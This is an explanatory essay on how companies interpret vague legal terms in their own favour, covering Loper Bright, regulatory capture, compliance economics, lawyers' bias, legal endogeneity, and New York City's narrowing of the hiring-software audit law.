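# When companies define the legal terms that bind them

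## How a company comes to define the rule it must follow

Many laws that govern business depend on vague terms, whose application to ordinary cases is open to reasonable dispute. A company must report a "substantial" risk or disclose a "material" fact, for example, and the company itself is usually the first to decide what those words cover. It may choose a narrow reading, so that the duty covers fewer products, events or people. That reading may be correct, but it may also be a strategic reading, which the company chooses for what it saves, whether or not it fits the text best. People have long asked whether companies tend to do this, and whether their readings then become the law in practice, in the regulation of chemicals, car emissions, securities and personal data. Laws on artificial intelligence have raised these questions again because so many of their central terms are new.

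A legislature first writes the term into a statute, sometimes with a definition that also contains vague words. An agency may then clarify the term through a regulation or informal guidance, or it may do nothing because it lacks the staff, legal power or interest. Meanwhile the law takes effect, and lawyers have to advise the company. They compare the text with what it sells or does, look at any guidance and at what competitors are doing, and settle on a reading. Managers turn that reading into a checklist or a product design, often without the reasoning behind it. Outsiders seldom see the reasoning either, because legal advice is confidential and a company that decides the law does not apply to it usually files nothing.

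Courts are the last to review a company's reading of a law, if they review it at all. Someone has to learn of the reading, have a legal right to challenge it and think the case worth the money, and a settlement ends the case without a ruling. Even a case that reaches the Supreme Court can leave the statute's meaning open. Some fishing companies challenged a federal rule that made vessel owners pay for monitors at sea, and lost in a trial court in 2021 and an appeals court in 2023. The US Supreme Court, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), then returned their case and a companion case to the lower courts without deciding whether the fisheries statute allowed the rule. James Madison, whom the Court quoted, thought all new laws "more or less obscure and equivocal" until discussion and litigation settled their meaning. Until a law's meaning is settled, the company's own reading is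 often the one in daily use.

Companies define the rules that bind them in three ways. The first is self-scoping, in which a company decides for itself whether a law applies to it or to one of its products. US wage law, for instance, exempts workers who provide "companionship services" to people who cannot care for themselves because of age or infirmity. The employer of an aide who mostly cooks and cleans has to decide whether that work counts as companionship.

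In self-classification, a company accepts that the law covers it and decides whether a particular event or fact meets the threshold for a legal duty. Federal law requires notice to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission when a licensed facility contains a defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard". An engineer who finds a cracked valve has to decide whether the crack could create such a hazard before anyone outside the plant knows about it. Congress directed agencies to define both this phrase and "companionship services". A good definition leaves less room for argument, but somebody inside the company still has to decide whether it covers a particular valve or aide.

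In the remaining form, the law requires the company to write its own standard. *Regulation as Delegation* (Bamberger 2006) gives the example of a 2003 rule for investment advisers who vote their clients' shares. Advisers must adopt policies "reasonably designed" to ensure that they vote in the clients' best interest. The Securities and Exchange Commission declined to supply even a list of approved procedures because, it said, advisers vary too much for one approach to fit them all. An adviser can still break the rule by having no policy or a careless one. But anyone checking its conduct would start with the policy it wrote, so a self-interested adviser would write a weak one.

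### Why lawmakers leave terms open

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, and a court gives a standard its content afterwards. Which is better depends largely on how much work each requires. A rule takes more work to write, because someone must decide in advance what the law ought to allow. A standard takes more work to use, because everyone subject to it must figure out what it requires, and a court must then do the same for past conduct. Rules therefore tend to be better where the same situation recurs thousands of times, and standards where cases are rare and unlike one another.

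This comparison counts the company's effort as a cost of finding the right answer. But a company that knows its own operations better than any regulator can also use vague wording to choose an interpretation that is cheap to comply with, which a number in the statute would have ruled out. A company can also get around a number by redesigning a product to fall just outside it. Many disputed terms are standards inside rules, where a vague term determines whether a precise duty applies. For example, New York City's law on hiring software requires a yearly audit of tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decision-making.

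Some vagueness is accidental. Legislators lack the time and expertise to solve every detailed problem themselves, de Figueiredo and Stiglitz write in a review of research on delegation, and the Supreme Court considers many ambiguities unintentional. Other ambiguities help a bill pass, because a loose word lets people who want different things vote for it.

Bamberger describes a more deliberate reason. Regulators who want to reduce a complex risk, such as a data breach, cannot list in advance everything that might cause one, and a partial list would draw companies' attention away from the causes it left out. Companies also differ, and each knows its own systems far better than an agency can. Economists who study contracts similarly conclude that the parties to an uncertain venture should leave some terms open for whoever has the best information to fill in later. The Federal Trade Commission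 took this approach in 2003, when it told financial firms to build data security programmes "appropriate to your size and complexity".

Bamberger sees this as the same kind of delegation that Congress makes when it leaves an agency to fill in a statute's details. But an agency must show that its decision was rational and responsive to the law's goals, and a court can review that decision. A company fills in the details in private and usually doesn't have to explain its decision to anyone. Bamberger also doubts that inspections and fines can make up for this lack of accountability, since it makes little sense to ask whether a company has "complied with" its own discretion.

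The analogy fits the adviser's voting policy better than it fits the cracked valve. Lawmakers give a company a choice when they require it to write its own standard, but not when they merely use a vague term. A company that is the first to interpret a vague term has no more authority over its meaning than anyone else. The Supreme Court took the same view of ambiguity in cases where no agency is involved, calling it "not a delegation to anybody".

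### What Loper Bright changed

From 1984 until 2024, federal courts reviewed agencies' readings of statutes under the *Chevron* doctrine, named for the case that began it. A court first asked whether Congress had answered the precise question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if the judges thought another reading was better. The original dispute was about the words "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency had let states treat a whole plant as a single source, so that a company could alter one piece of equipment without a new permit as long as the plant's total emissions did not rise. An environmental group sued, and the agency's reading won, as the oil company Chevron had wanted, so deference to agencies did not always work against industry.

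*Loper Bright* ended *Chevron* deference. The Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies work and how courts review them, requires judges to decide questions of law using their independent judgment. It reasoned that a statute has a single best meaning, and that if an interpretation "is not the best, it is not permissible". Judges may still learn from an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has held it since. Earlier rulings that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* still stand.

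Congress can still let an agency define a term. The Court gave the companionship and nuclear provisions as examples of express delegation, and added that a word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" can leave an agency room to choose. In those cases a judge checks that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. Lawmakers can no longer count on a court to treat their silence as a grant of power. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook on legal definitions of AI, overstates the ruling when it claims in its introduction that lawmakers can no longer give agencies the responsibility for defining terms.

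Early results show a moderate drop in how often courts accept agencies' readings of the law. *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era* (2026), by the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group critical of the ruling, examined 91 federal decisions from roughly the first fourteen months. Agencies' readings prevailed in 57 percent of them, against about 70 percent historically, and agencies did best where a court found that Congress had meant to give them discretion. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* found a similar historical rate, with appeals courts upholding 71 percent of 1,558 agency interpretations from 2003 to 2013. The rates before and after the ruling are only loosely comparable, because agencies and their opponents choose different disputes to litigate once the test changes. In *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), the Americans for Prosperity Foundation welcomes the drop as consistent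 with the ruling's purpose.

The ruling can help or hurt a regulated company. The company can now more easily challenge a federal agency's strict definition in court, but anyone else with the right to sue can also more easily challenge a lenient one. Where the agency has issued no definition, little changes, because courts never had to defer to the company. The ruling does not bind state courts on state law, and it does not apply in the European Union, where judges follow their own doctrines.

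### Capture, and capture through interpretation

People speak of regulatory capture when they suspect that a regulator serves the companies it oversees. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, whose 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation" argued that industries acquire regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit. The article never used that phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

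Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, apply a stricter test. They define capture as the process or result by which regulation, "in law or application", repeatedly moves away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They say anyone who alleges capture should give a falsifiable account of the public interest, show that policy shifted away from it, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it. Profit alone does not prove capture, since almost any policy leaves some companies better off. They also treat capture as a matter of degree, weak if the regulation still does more good than harm and strong if the public would be better off without it or with a wholesale replacement.

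Their test requires some measure of the public interest, and Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests looking to the statutes Congress has passed. This is of limited help when a term is vague, because the statute's meaning is itself in dispute. One then has to rely on the law's plain purpose.

Capture through interpretation occurs when regulators or courts adopt a regulated industry's reading of a legal term in a way that benefits the industry and harms the public. An understaffed agency may base its guidance on what companies already do, or a judge may accept the industry's account of normal practice. Since courts give extra weight to an agency's early and consistent view, an industry that persuades an agency to adopt its reading soon after a law passes gains an advantage that can last for decades. If a company uses its reading only internally, the public may still be harmed, but the problem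 is then evasion or weak enforcement.

Lobbying over a law's text is different from interpreting it. When an industry persuades a legislature to delete a clause, the law itself changes, and a company that obeys the new version is not reading it narrowly. Such lobbying can produce capture in Stigler's sense, but it can also fail. Unlike a change of interpretation inside a company, it leaves a record of drafts, amendments and votes. Companies can also combine the two, for example by asking for a vague word in a bill and later interpreting it in their own favour.

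### Signs that a reading was strategic

A strategic reading and an honest mistake can look identical from outside, so evidence that a reading was strategic has to be indirect. The most visible evidence is a later rejection by a court or an agency. A final court ruling establishes that the reading was legally wrong but reveals little about motive, because careful lawyers also lose. Federal agencies lost 43 percent of the disputes in the Center for Progressive Reform's count, which does not mean that all of those readings were cynical. An agency's rejection carries less weight than a court's because new leadership can reverse it. A reading that no one has rejected may never have been challenged.

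Motive is easier to infer when readings of a legal term vary with companies' incentives. For example, a company might call an event minor when a regulator asks and serious when it files an insurance claim, or the companies with the most to lose from a duty might consistently conclude that it does not apply to them. Such a pattern can point to self-interest without any access to private files. But companies with different incentives usually differ in other ways, such as what they sell, and the same word can properly mean different things in two laws. The evidence is strongest when one company reads the same term in two ways at the same time.

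Internal documents can show motive directly, so they come closest to proving the intent that Carpenter and Moss require. They are also scarce, and those that surface through lawsuits and leaks probably over-represent the worst conduct. A memo that mentions savings does not prove that savings determined the company's choice, and a reading chosen for bad reasons may still be the right one. A stated plan also does not prove that the plan worked. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the federal railroad commission but "to utilize it". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss object that it records only what one interested observer expected the commission to become.

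Sometimes no revealing document exists because nobody made a choice. Bamberger traces many corporate failures to routines that companies build for efficiency but that filter out the risks regulation is meant to catch, even when everyone involved means well. A reading of the rule that emerges this way serves the company without being strategic, and it falls outside Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, though it may harm the public just as much as a deliberate one.

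If a regulator tightens a definition and reports that had been rare suddenly become common, that is good evidence that the old wording was holding them back, and the companies evidently could have filed them earlier. It is weaker evidence of bad faith, since a scrupulous company also changes its conduct when the law changes, and a new enforcement budget or a public scandal in the same year may have contributed. Unchanged reporting is even harder to interpret, because the company may have read the old term broadly from the start or may be ignoring the new definition.

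## Why a company might read a vague rule narrowly, and why it might not

Economists who study law enforcement often start by assuming that a company cares only about money. Reading a law narrowly saves the company the cost of complying for some product or event, but it may have to pay a penalty if someone challenges the reading and wins. In this simple model, the narrow reading is profitable when the cost it saves is larger than the chance of a penalty multiplied by the size of the penalty.

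Suppose a law requires safety tests for any product that poses a "substantial" risk, and a company sells a cleaning spray that might qualify. The tests cost $1 million, and the penalty for wrongly skipping them is $10 million. The company's lawyers see a 25 percent chance that the regulator will notice the untested spray, a 50 percent chance that it will then sue, and a 60 percent chance that the judge will reject the company's narrow reading of "substantial". The company pays the penalty only if all three happen, a 7.5 percent chance, so the expected penalty is $750,000, which is less than the cost of the tests.

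Now suppose the law mentions cleaning sprays by name. A judge would certainly rule against the company, so the overall chance of a penalty rises to 12.5 percent and the expected penalty to $1.25 million. Testing is now cheaper, although the regulator is no more likely to notice a violation than before.

Real companies can rarely put numbers on these chances. They may lose customers as well as money, and some managers obey a law simply because it is the law. A more basic problem is that the example offers only two choices, when a company can usually decide how narrowly to read a rule.

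### How uncertainty can make a company do more than it must

Suppose the company sells four product lines, ranging from plainly risky to nearly harmless, and each costs $1 million to test. The best reading of "substantial" covers the two riskiest lines. But nobody can be sure where a court would draw the boundary, so the chance of a fine rises with each line the company leaves untested. The table shows the company's expected gain, in millions of dollars, compared with testing everything.

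| Lines tested | Testing cost saved | Chance of a fine | Gain if the fine is $2m | Gain if the fine is $5m | Gain if the fine is $10m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 5% | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 20% | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 50% | 2.0 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| 0 | 4 | 80% | 2.4 | 0 | −4.0 |

With a $2 million fine, the company does best by testing nothing. With a $5 million fine, it tests the two lines that the law covers, and with a $10 million fine, it tests three. The wording is equally vague in every case. The company over-complies when the fine is $10 million because testing a third line costs $1 million but cuts the chance of a fine from 20 percent to 5 percent, which saves the company $1.5 million on average.

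Enforcement matters as much as the size of the fine. If the regulator checked only one company in ten, each chance in the table would be a tenth as large, and the company would test nothing even with a $10 million fine. It would also test nothing if the term were so vague that the chance of a fine was, say, 20 percent whatever the company did, because testing would not reduce that chance.

Calfee and Craswell analysed this problem in general terms in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a Federal Trade Commission working paper, though later writers usually credit the result to their 1986 article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*. They imagine a company that chooses its level x of some harmful activity. A railroad, for example, raises the risk of fire in nearby fields by running more trains or spending less on spark arresters. The company gains B(x) and other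 people suffer harm L(x). With probability F(x), a court later decides that x was too high and makes the company pay for all the harm. The company therefore expects to end up with B(x) − F(x)L(x).

The best level of the activity for society, x*, is the point where a small increase would benefit the company exactly as much as it would harm everyone else. Whether the company stops there depends on two amounts, in which a prime marks the rate at which a quantity grows with x. The first, [1 − F(x*)]L′(x*), is the part of any additional harm that the company expects never to pay for, which gives it a reason to go further. The second, F′(x*)L(x*), is the increase in the chance of liability multiplied by the full amount the company would owe, which gives it a reason to hold back. The company under-complies if the first amount is larger and over-complies if the second is larger.

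The way a court calculates damages can therefore decide whether a company reads a vague rule narrowly. Some courts make a company pay only for the harm beyond what the law allowed, so a slight violation costs it almost nothing. Calfee and Craswell show that uncertainty then leads only to under-compliance, because the company gains little by staying well within the legal limit.

They also show that even if judges are equally likely to be too strict and too lenient, companies may consistently do too much or too little. In the case they work through, where companies pay damages for the full harm, under-compliance is most likely when proper care would remove almost all of the risk, because little harm then remains for a court to award damages for. Doubling a penalty because wrongdoers pay only half the time works if companies pay only for the excess harm, but it is too severe if they pay for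 all of it. All of these results assume a company that is indifferent to risk. One that dislikes risk will lean further towards over-compliance when it faces damages for the full harm.

Companies do sometimes over-comply, as when listed companies in the US report cyber incidents without first deciding that the rule requires it. Some also ask for clearer law. In a 2017 summary of their paper *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Baker and Raskolnikov conclude that more uncertainty harms companies when larger deviations from the law are more likely to attract enforcement. Greater uncertainty makes a company more likely to fall far short of what the law required. It also makes the company more likely to do far more than required, but the company gains nothing from that. Baker and Raskolnikov therefore find it unsurprising that large, well-advised corporations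 lobby agencies to clarify vague standards, and will even accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear.

This argument depends on the regulator being able to see how far each company has strayed. If a company decides that a law does not apply to it and files nothing, the regulator may have no way to tell a small deviation from a large one, and the company has less reason to want clarity. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, also favours clear rules. It sets aside the usual economic theory of deterrence, under which uncertainty can either raise or lower compliance, and concludes that companies tend to take more compliant positions when uncertainty is lower.

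### Lawyers tend to believe their own side

In the cleaning spray example, the 60 percent chance of losing in court was the lawyers' estimate. Experiments on legal disputes suggest that people who represent one side tend to overrate its chances, even when they are trying to be accurate.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues gave pairs of people the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One person played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each guessed what a judge who had read the same pages had awarded, with a small bonus for a close guess. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and every five minutes without agreement cost both money in pretend legal fees.

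The researchers told some pairs their roles before they read the testimony, and told the others only after they had read it and made their guesses. As Autor (2006) explains to students in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, people who learned their roles late should disagree less and settle more often, because it is easier to process evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate already made. From this comparison, the researchers concluded that the bias itself causes negotiations to fail. Across their experiments with this case, people playing the motorcyclist guessed an award almost twice as large, on average, as people playing the driver.

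Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) then tested a remedy in *Creating Convergence*. They had 98 business students bargain over the same case, and asked half of the pairs to write down the weaknesses of their own side first. Of those pairs, 4 percent failed to settle, against 35 percent of the others. The two sides' guesses differed by about $4,700 on average, compared with about $21,800 among the others. In the team's earlier research, telling people about the bias had not worked. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think that they themselves were immune.

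A dispute about a road accident is mostly about facts, and the people in these experiments played the parties rather than their lawyers. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, came closer to testing how a lawyer reads a vague rule. In classes at two leading US law schools, 391 students took part in mock Supreme Court arguments about an insider trading case. One disputed question was what counts as a "personal benefit" to the person who leaks the information. Spamann randomly assigned each student to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or act as a judge. Most students had half an hour or less to read the materials and ten minutes for the argument.

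Afterwards, Spamann asked them who they thought would win in the real Supreme Court. Over 50 percent of the students who had argued for the government predicted it would win, against less than 20 percent of those who had argued for the defendant. The students who had acted as judges fell in between. In two of the six semesters, Spamann reminded half of the students that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers, but the reminder had no detectable effect. The sides were assigned at random, so the gap can't come from students choosing the side they already agreed with.

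Students in a classroom may not behave like experienced lawyers, and one insider trading case cannot represent every vague term. Spamann cites earlier research in which practising lawyers' predictions about their own cases also favoured their clients, although those lawyers had some choice about whom to represent. Stark and Milyavsky, who tested 468 students at twelve US law schools, also write that lawyers and law students who represent a side are overconfident on average.

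A field study of Pennsylvania schools found similar behaviour where real money was at stake. Teachers' unions and school boards often argue about pay by citing pay in comparable districts, so each side has to decide which districts are comparable. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review this study alongside the laboratory work and see the same self-serving bias in both. But the field study was not an experiment, and as Autor points out, the negotiators may have answered strategically.

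This bias makes a narrow reading look safer to a company than it is. If the lawyers in the cleaning-spray example put the chance of losing in court at 40 percent when it is really 60 percent, the expected penalty appears to be $500,000 instead of $750,000. Because lawyers can make this error in good faith, a confident memo defending a narrow reading is only weak evidence that the company chose that reading to save money. The experiments also suggest an easy precaution, which is to have the lawyer write out the best case against the company's reading before anyone relies on it. A compliance lawyer whose job is to keep the company out of trouble might be biased in the other direction, but none of these experiments tested that role.

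### When a vague rule is harder to exploit

Accounting is a useful test of whether vague wording invites abuse, because regulators have long debated whether its standards should contain precise rules or broad principles. A precise standard might treat a lease as a form of debt if it covers at least 75 percent of an asset's useful life, while a less precise one might set the threshold at "most" of its life. A company that wants to keep debt off its books could argue about the word "most", but it could also comply with the precise standard by writing a lease for 74 percent.

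Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, ran two experiments with chief financial officers. When the standard was less precise, the officers were less likely to report aggressively, meaning in a way that flattered the company, and they agreed with one another more. A strong audit committee (the board members who oversee financial reporting) made aggressive reporting less likely under the more precise standard but had no effect under the less precise one.

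Kang and Lin (2011), in *Effects of the type of accounting standards*, reached a similar conclusion in an experiment with 96 senior accounting students. When the students had a motive to report aggressively, they did so more often under rules than under principles. Kang and Lin argue that a manager with such a motive can use a rule's numerical threshold as a guide to how far to go.

These findings are evidence against the idea that companies always exploit vagueness, but they may not apply widely. Auditors and investors read a company's accounts, and a financial officer who stretches a vague standard cannot point to a number as a defence. In the table's terms, the chance of trouble rises with each step away from the best reading, and in that case uncertainty makes companies cautious. But when a company privately decides that a law does not apply to it, auditors and investors do not read that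 decision. *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, a later paper, also notes that the earlier experiments looked only at people with short-term incentives, and that managers whose pay depends on long-term goals might respond to precision differently.

### When courts accept what companies already do

The discussion so far has treated the court as an outsider that decides, with some error, what the law requires. The sociologist of law Lauren Edelman argued that companies also influence what courts think the law requires. She called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the content of the law comes partly from the organisations it regulates.

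The theory grew out of US employment discrimination law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 and related statutes forbid discrimination but do not say what an employer must do to avoid it. Employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, partly to show that they took the law seriously. As these spread, personnel managers came to equate them with compliance. Employers' lawyers reassured clients that such measures would protect them and later argued the same in court. Judges, many of whom had led organisations or represented large ones, increasingly treated having a policy as a sign that the employer had not discriminated.

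In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman, Krieger, Eliason and colleagues (2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students read each opinion and recorded how the judge treated 45 kinds of policies, offices and procedures. The researchers counted deference only when a judge used a policy as evidence of fair treatment without seriously asking whether it worked. They did not count cases where a judge examined a policy even briefly and approved it, so the measure probably understates how often judges gave employers the benefit of the doubt.

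In a 1984 case, for example, an employer said that it had dismissed a worker as part of a general reduction in staff. An appeals court faulted the worker for not using the company's grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be "useless". It also did not question whether the reduction was real, although he was the only employee who had lost his job. In another case, an employer's harassment policy required an employee to complain first to her supervisor, who was the man she accused. The judge acknowledged this but still ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do".

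This kind of deference became more common over time. It appeared in 20 to 30 percent of trial court opinions during the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35 percent by 1999. In the appeals courts, the researchers found none before 1980, but almost 30 percent of opinions contained it by the mid-1990s. Judges deferred most often when the employee had little power and when the case depended on something they could not observe, such as the employer's motive.

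Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, examined who won in the same opinions. After they adjusted for the type of case, the court and the judge's politics, the employee's odds of winning anything were about two thirds lower for each policy that a judge accepted without scrutiny. The drop was only slightly larger for each policy that the judge had examined and found adequate. The association was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees more than conservative judges did.

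A judge may decide for the employer first and then cite the policy to justify the decision. Krieger and colleagues accept that written opinions cannot settle whether this happens, but they doubt that it fully explains the pattern. The pattern held when they compared opinions by the same judge. It also held in cases in which the employer asked to win without a trial, where judges may not draw inferences in the employer's favour. They add that, either way, employers learn from a body of such rulings that an ineffective policy will still protect them.

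The public loses from this only if the policies do not prevent discrimination. Research that Krieger and colleagues cite found that hiring and promotion targets for which an employer is accountable increased the number of women and minority managers, while common measures such as diversity training did little. If that is right, judges were accepting a weak account of what the law requires, which employers had developed and which suited them. This fits the definition of capture through interpretation. It probably does not meet Carpenter and Moss's stricter test, which requires the industry to have intended the change, because a personnel manager who sets up a grievance procedure may sincerely want it to work.

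The evidence also ends in 1999 and covers only disputes that reached a written opinion, so it misses employees whose lawyers told them not to sue. Part of the change came from the Supreme Court, which made harassment policies and complaint procedures legally relevant in two 1998 decisions. But those decisions do not explain the whole pattern, because judges deferred more often in cases about an employer's motive than in harassment cases.

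### Two accounts of privacy staff

*Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's book on the theory, examines when these largely symbolic measures might be effective. Two books about the people who handle privacy inside companies give very different impressions.

In *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Kenneth Bamberger, the legal scholar who described regulation as delegation, and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers and others in the United States and four European countries. They found that companies in the US and Germany had done the most to build privacy into their decisions, despite very different laws. They gave much of the credit in the US to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a broad ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices. Companies could not satisfy such an open standard with a checklist, and the commission kept bringing public cases that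 showed its expectations were changing. Managers needed someone who could anticipate the next case, which gave privacy officers influence they would not have had administering fixed rules. State laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches also helped by making failures public and expensive.

Ari Waldman's *Industry Unbound* (2021), based on interviews with privacy staff, lawyers and engineers in the technology industry, describes privacy staff as being in a much weaker position. Many of them cared about their work, but their companies encouraged them to think of privacy mainly as a matter of giving users notice and choices, turned legal duties into forms to complete, and kept them at a distance from the engineers who designed the products. Waldman sees this as an example of Edelman's process in privacy law. Employees who believe they are protecting users end up producing evidence of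 compliance, while the company goes on collecting data much as before.

The two books differ partly because they draw on conversations with different people. Bamberger and Mulligan concentrated on senior officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. Such people are likely to work for companies that take privacy seriously and to describe their own influence generously. Waldman also spoke to people further down, where one can see whether a policy changes a product. The books also examine different things. A privacy officer can gain a larger budget and regular access to the chief executive while the company still reads its legal duties narrowly, so both accounts could be true of the same company.

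Timing and enforcement may explain some of the remaining difference. Bamberger and Mulligan did their interviews when the commission's privacy cases were still fairly new and hard for companies to predict. Once lawyers have learned what a regulator usually asks for, they can turn it into a routine, and the uncertainty that gave privacy officers their influence fades. This fits the economic model, in which a vague standard makes a company careful only while carelessness noticeably raises its chance of a penalty. But both books rely largely on what people in the industry said about their own work. To test the explanation, researchers would need to follow the same companies as enforcement became stronger or weaker, and check how their products changed as well as their privacy departments.

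## New York City's hiring law and "substantially assist or replace"

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* was the first law in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. They may use the tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and they have published a summary of the results on their website. They must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

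The audit is mostly arithmetic. In an example from the city's rules, a tool that screens résumés advances 667 of 1,390 men, or 48 percent, and 555 of 1,181 women, or 47 percent. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an "impact ratio" of 0.979. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women, comparing each with the group the tool selects most often. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and can lead to closer scrutiny. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may keep using a tool after publishing a bad result, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

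An employer first has to decide whether the law covers its software. The law applies to software that produces a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, which the employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making. It exempts tools such as spreadsheets and junk email filters. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, knew of no product on the market that fully replaced human judgment in hiring, so in practice the law's reach depended on the meaning of "substantially assist".

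### How the city narrowed the phrase

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined the phrase in a draft rule in September 2022. An employer would need an audit if it relied on the software's output alone, if it gave the output more weight than any other criterion, or if it used the output to "overrule or modify" conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), an advocacy group, objected that this definition was already narrower than the statute.

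Business groups wanted an even narrower definition. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) asked the department to delete the condition about overruling or modifying, or at least to strike or clarify the words "or modify". The Consumer Data Industry Association (2022), which represents credit bureaus and background-check companies, also wanted the condition deleted, and it asked the department to exempt tools that do not result in a final employment decision. In December 2022 the department published a second draft without the words "or modify". It said that it had made its revisions in response to public comments and that this one would ensure that the definition "is focused". The final rule, adopted in April 2023, kept the new wording.

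Under the final rule, software substantially assists or replaces human discretion only if the employer does one of three things:

- it relies solely on the software's output and considers nothing else;
- it gives the output more weight than any other single criterion;
- it uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgment.

Suppose a recruiter ranks an applicant second after an interview, and a low software score moves the applicant down to fourth. Under the first draft, the employer would have needed an audit because the score modified a human conclusion. Under the final rule, the employer can argue that it needs no audit because the score adjusted the recruiter's ranking without overruling it. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2023) called the change a loophole that "could swallow the law", because an employer could label the software's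 output a recommendation that staff then rubber-stamp. It proposed covering any tool whose output is "an important or significant factor" in a decision.

The condition about weight probably matters more. The research institute Data & Society (2023) warned that the test would exclude most hiring tools on the market, and asked how anyone would measure the weight of a score. Read literally, the rule covers a score that counts for 20 percent of a decision if eight other factors count for 10 percent each, but not a score that counts for 49 percent if an interview counts for 51. An employer whose recruiters glance at a score before they speak to an applicant hasn't assigned any percentages, so it can describe the weights however it likes.

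The department rejected some of industry's requests. It kept the condition about overruling, and the final rule includes an example in which an employer needs an audit even though it uses the tool only for early screening of applicants. The department also widened the draft definition of machine learning after Data & Society criticised it as too narrow.

The deletion of "or modify" is good evidence that business groups influenced the rule, since the Chamber had asked for that change two months earlier. It is weaker evidence of capture through interpretation, because the larger restriction, that a score must outweigh every other factor, was already in the first draft, which predated the Chamber's letter. Lobbying may also have shaped that draft. People who knew how the law was drafted told Groves and colleagues that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Their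 accounts are hard to check, and the researchers were not neutral in the dispute, because one of them, Metcalf, had signed Data & Society's comment on the rule.

### What a missing audit means

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out how many employers were following the law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. In October and November 2023, 155 trained students at Cornell University looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They searched as a determined job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its profiles on two job sites. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report, and only 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice.

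An employer needs an audit only if it uses a tool that meets the city's test, and outsiders cannot see whether it does. The roughly 95 percent of these employers that published no audit may therefore not have broken the law. The researchers use the term null compliance for this situation, in which the public doesn't know enough to call missing paperwork a violation. They found 18 employers that had published audits but could not count how many were required to. If the law covered only those 18, all of them published what they had to, but if it covered 200, only 9 percent complied.

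Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have sent its notices by email, as the rule allows. It may have posted the documents somewhere hard to find, through carelessness or on purpose. It may not know about the law, or may still be looking for an auditor, and in either case it would be violating the law if it used a covered tool in the meantime. It may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, which could be a correct reading, an honest mistake or a strategic reading. Or it may have paid for an audit and then decided that publishing the results was too risky.

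Even the 18 published reports are an imperfect measure of compliance. One employer argued in a long disclaimer before its audit that its tool was not covered, so it may have done more than it had to, as Calfee and Craswell's model predicts for some companies facing an uncertain rule. The students may also have missed some documents. But the researchers drew their sample from a list of employers that hire Cornell graduates, and had added employers already known to have published audits. The 5 percent rate may therefore overstate how common published audits were among New York employers.

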